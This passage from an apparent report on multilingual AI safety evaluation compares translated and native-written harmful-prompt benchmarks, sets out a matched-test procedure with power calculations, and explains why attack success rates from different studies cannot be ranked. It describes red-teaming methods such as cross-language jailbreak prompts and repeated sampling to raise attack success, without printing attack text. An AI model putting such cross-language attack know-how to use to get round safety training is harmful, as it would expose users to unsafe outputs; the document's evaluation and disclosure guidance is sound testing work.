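The Forum's brief also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product. The product may have additional filters, so a tester who sees only the product can't tell whether the model or a filter failed in a particular language. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Forum wants testers to measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, which a refusal rate does not show. The brief mentions translationese but does not ask for a control to measure its effect.

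Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. They call translation from English the dominant method, but their counts do not show how many benchmarks use it. Only 2 of the 37 (5%) are fully translated, 8 are fully native-written, 2 are fully synthetic and 25 are hybrids. At most 27 of the 37 (73%) contain any translated text, and that assumes every hybrid does.

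The categories are also rough. The review classifies MultiJail as a hybrid, although all of its non-English prompts are translations. When a second rater scored 12 of the benchmarks, agreement on how much native material each contained was low (kappa = 0.21).

### Translated or native-written prompts?

Translated benchmarks have the advantage that each request exists in every language. A tester can therefore compare results pair by pair, and a difference cannot come from one language having harder requests. *Lost in Translation?* describes its translated prompts as a controlled probe and calls such benchmarks a necessary but not sufficient first step.

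They are also cheap. That study covered five Indian languages with 280 prompts each, using free translation software and student reviewers. By contrast, Mustafa and Wu report that AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 native items in 15 African languages, took the work of more than 20 institutions. Another project paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt material into 28 languages.

Native-written prompts are closer to what people type, and they can cover harms an English benchmark leaves out. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, has seven local categories, including regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the state philosophy. It also found that models gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian than in formal Indonesian, the style a translator is likely to choose.

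Mustafa and Wu argue that native-written benchmarks reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss. This is plausible, but some of their evidence doesn't separate the effect of native writing from the effect of difficulty. They cite FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark with an attack success rate of 53% against ChatGPT, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other Chinese benchmarks. The other two used simpler prompts, so the difference may come from how misleading the FLAMES prompts were designed to be.

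Being native-written does not make a collection representative, either. About two thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark, came from Egypt.

The choice between translated and native-written prompts depends on what the test is meant to find out. Translated prompts show whether a model treats the same request differently after translation, and with a suitable control they can show how much of the difference is due to language. This is what a researcher studying how safety training carries over across languages needs to know. Native-written prompts show how a model handles the harmful requests that speakers of a language might actually make, which is more urgent for a developer about to release a model in Indonesia.

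### A procedure for a matched test

The following steps are for a test that tries to isolate the effect of language.

1. State the comparison before collecting any answers. Name the models, the languages and the main outcome, which could be the refusal rate or the rate of unsafe compliance. Decide whether to average over answers or to count a request as a failure if any answer is unsafe.

2. Build matched prompts. Write each harmful request in English and translate it, keeping the surrounding instructions and the required answer language the same. New requests are better than public ones, which models may know from training. Specifying the answer language matters because models often choose for themselves. In the joint test, one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

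3. Audit the translations. Ask at least two native speakers to rate meaning and bluntness separately, before they see any answers. A single rating for meaning could easily let "copy" pass as a translation of "forge". If a request fails in one language, remove it from all of them.

4. Add harmless twins and at least one translation control. Only 5 of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review systematically measure refusals or false alarms on harmless material. The cheapest translation control is to translate the prompts back into English and test them as a third set. If the tester can find writers in both languages, the crossed design is better.

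5. Collect several answers to each prompt, at the settings that users normally get. The joint test used a single run after checking in a few languages that repeated runs agreed.

6. Validate the judge in each language, including English. Native speakers should label a random sample of answers as refusals, unsafe compliance or deflections, without seeing the judge's labels or the model's name. If unsafe answers are rare, the sample needs extra answers that look unsafe, with weights to correct for the oversampling.

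7. Analyse the pairs. Calculate the difference for each request, give an interval for the average difference, and correct for the number of tests. Do the same for the translation control.

Repeated answers can't replace more prompts. Suppose the true difference between two languages varies from request to request with variance *v*, and random variation between answers adds variance *w* to the difference measured from one answer in each language. With *n* requests and *k* answers per version, the variance of the average difference is

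(*v* + *w* ÷ *k*) ÷ *n*.

Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the second term, while adding prompts reduces both. Five answers to each of 250 prompts therefore give a less precise estimate than one answer to each of 1,250 prompts.

Step 6 also allows a correction. Rearranging the earlier formula for the judge's measured unsafe rate, here called *m*, gives the estimated true rate:

*u* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

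For Model 1 in Japanese, *m* was 10.25%. The judge flagged 41 of the 81 unacceptable answers and no acceptable ones, so *s* is 0.506 and *f* is zero. The corrected rate is 10.25% ÷ 0.506 = 20.25%, which matches the human count because all 400 answers had human labels. With a smaller sample, *s* and *f* would be uncertain, and the interval for the corrected rate should include that uncertainty.

### How many prompts does a test need?

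The answer depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect and how often the two versions of a request get different results. Let *d* be the difference in refusal rates and *D* the share of discordant pairs, in which the model refuses only one version. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. With one answer per version and a significance limit of 0.05, the approximate number of pairs is

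*n* = [1.96 √*D* + 0.84 √(*D* − *d*²)]² ÷ *d*².

For a 5-point difference with 8% discordant pairs,

*n* = [1.96 × 0.283 + 0.84 × 0.278]² ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 250.

In a test of that size, about 20 pairs would be discordant, roughly 16 in one direction and 4 in the other. The exact coin-toss test described earlier is slightly less sensitive, so 270 or 280 pairs would be safer.

| Difference to detect (points) | Discordant pairs (%) | Number of tests | Pairs needed |
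|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 250 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 500 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 385 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 695 |
| 10 | 16 | 1 | 125 |

The third row uses the strictest threshold in Holm's method, 0.05 ÷ 6. Both values for discordant pairs are realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' component study, 7% of DeepSeek's pairs and 16% of Mistral's were discordant in the main Spanish comparison. With 190 behaviours and 8% discordant pairs, the study would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a 5-point difference, even before correcting for multiple tests.

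The numbers apply to each comparison reported separately. With 100 prompts per type of harm, as in three of the joint test's categories, and 16% of pairs discordant, a tester could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

### Why attack success rates from different studies can't be ranked

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each rate must validly measure its quantity. The paper shows how published comparisons fail both conditions.

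In one study, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The researchers collected 392 answers per request for the new attack and picked the one that looked most harmful, but collected only one answer per request for the older attack. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. For the same reason, multilingual studies get a higher success rate when they count a request as successful if it works in any language than when they average across languages.

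The requests can also differ in how harmful they are. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activity that another study had classed as forbidden. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety.

A judge can create a false difference between two models even when it is equally accurate on both. In one of their examples, half of each model's answers are actually unsafe and the judge is right 80% of the time for both. The measured unsafe rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms for the first model and misses more unsafe answers from the second. The same can happen with one model in two languages, as the earlier English and Igbo example showed, so a tester should report false alarms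 and missed unsafe answers separately.

*Lost in Translation?* shows what can go wrong when a multilingual study takes a baseline from another study. The three models it tested refused an average of 39.3% of its English prompts. But its comparison between language families used results from Derner and Batistič, who found an English refusal rate of 82.7% in a different setup.

| Language | Refusal rate (%) | Difference from its own English rate (points) | Difference from the borrowed English rate (points) |
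|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 43.8 | +4.5 | −38.9 |
| Marathi | 40.7 | +1.4 | −42.0 |
| Assamese | 29.9 | −9.4 | −52.8 |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | −17.3 | −60.7 |
| Kannada | 21.4 | −17.9 | −61.3 |

The paper calls the comparison conceptual but still concludes that safety collapses completely in Indian languages. Refusals did not fall in Hindi or Marathi when compared with the paper's own English prompts, and they fell in the other three languages by much less than the borrowed baseline suggests.

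It is safer to compare two studies by the gap each found between languages. Even those gaps depend on the prompts, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B on RefusEU and RTP-LX showed. To rank two models, a tester has to run both on the same prompts with the same number of tries, and check that the judge scores both models' answers by the same standard.

### Publishing results without publishing attacks

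Other researchers need enough detail to check a result, but they rarely need the harmful prompts themselves. The Frontier Model Forum recommends being open about methods and aggregate results while keeping sensitive items private. Private items are also less likely to end up in a model's training data, and the Forum recommends protecting test sets and regularly replacing items.

The institutes in the joint test put their datasets in a public repository, while *Lost in Translation?* makes its datasets available on request. Public release is easier to justify for prompts asking about pirated software than for prompts asking about weapons.

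A useful report can include the following without giving any attack wording:

- the number of prompts in each language and type of harm, how the testers chose them, and how many they removed at each stage
- the translation system and its version, the instructions to human translators, and the audit ratings
- the exact model versions, settings, dates and number of answers per prompt
- refusals, unsafe compliance and deflections in each language, with the results for harmless prompts and the translation control
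- the number of pairs in which the model refused both versions, neither, only the English one or only the other
- the judge's errors in each language and how often the human raters disagreed

Testers can also release the results for each request under a code number, so that others can repeat the paired analysis without seeing its text. A harmless placeholder, such as the diary prompt, is enough to show the structure of a test. If a combination of language and prompt structure works unusually well against a model in use, the testers should tell the developer before publishing and leave the combination out of the public version.

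Prompts can also leak before publication, through any translator, online translation service or labelling platform that handles them. The Forum notes that many of these have not been vetted for dangerous material. For the most sensitive requests, testers may have to translate on their own computers and accept a somewhat worse translation, which makes the audit and the translation control more important.
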